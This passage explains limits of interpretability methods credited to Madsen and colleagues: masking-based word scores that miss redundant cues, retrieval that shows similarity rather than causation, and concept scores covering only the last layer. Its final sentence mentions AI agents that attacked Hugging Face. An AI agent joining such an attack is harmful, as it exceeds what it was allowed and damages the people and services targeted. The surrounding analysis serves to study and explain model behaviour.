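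The scores for input words have a different weakness. To score a word, the method masks it, runs the model again and records the change in the logit. The score therefore measures the effect of that intervention, and it becomes a prediction only when we use it for a new one, such as masking two words together. Suppose a prompt mentions both the Space Needle and Puget Sound, and either is enough for the model to answer "Seattle". Each then gets a score of 0. If we added the scores, we would predict that masking both changes nothing, but the answer would probably disappear.

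The model also retrieves training texts that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not causation, so a retrieved text may have had no influence on the answer.

Finally, the concept scores explain only the last step of the computation. They show how much "landmarks" added to "Seattle", but not why the earlier layers made "landmarks" active. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable. A list of concepts may be enough to explain one word, but an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face produces millions of tokens, and exact scores for each token would not by themselves explain why it joined the attack.
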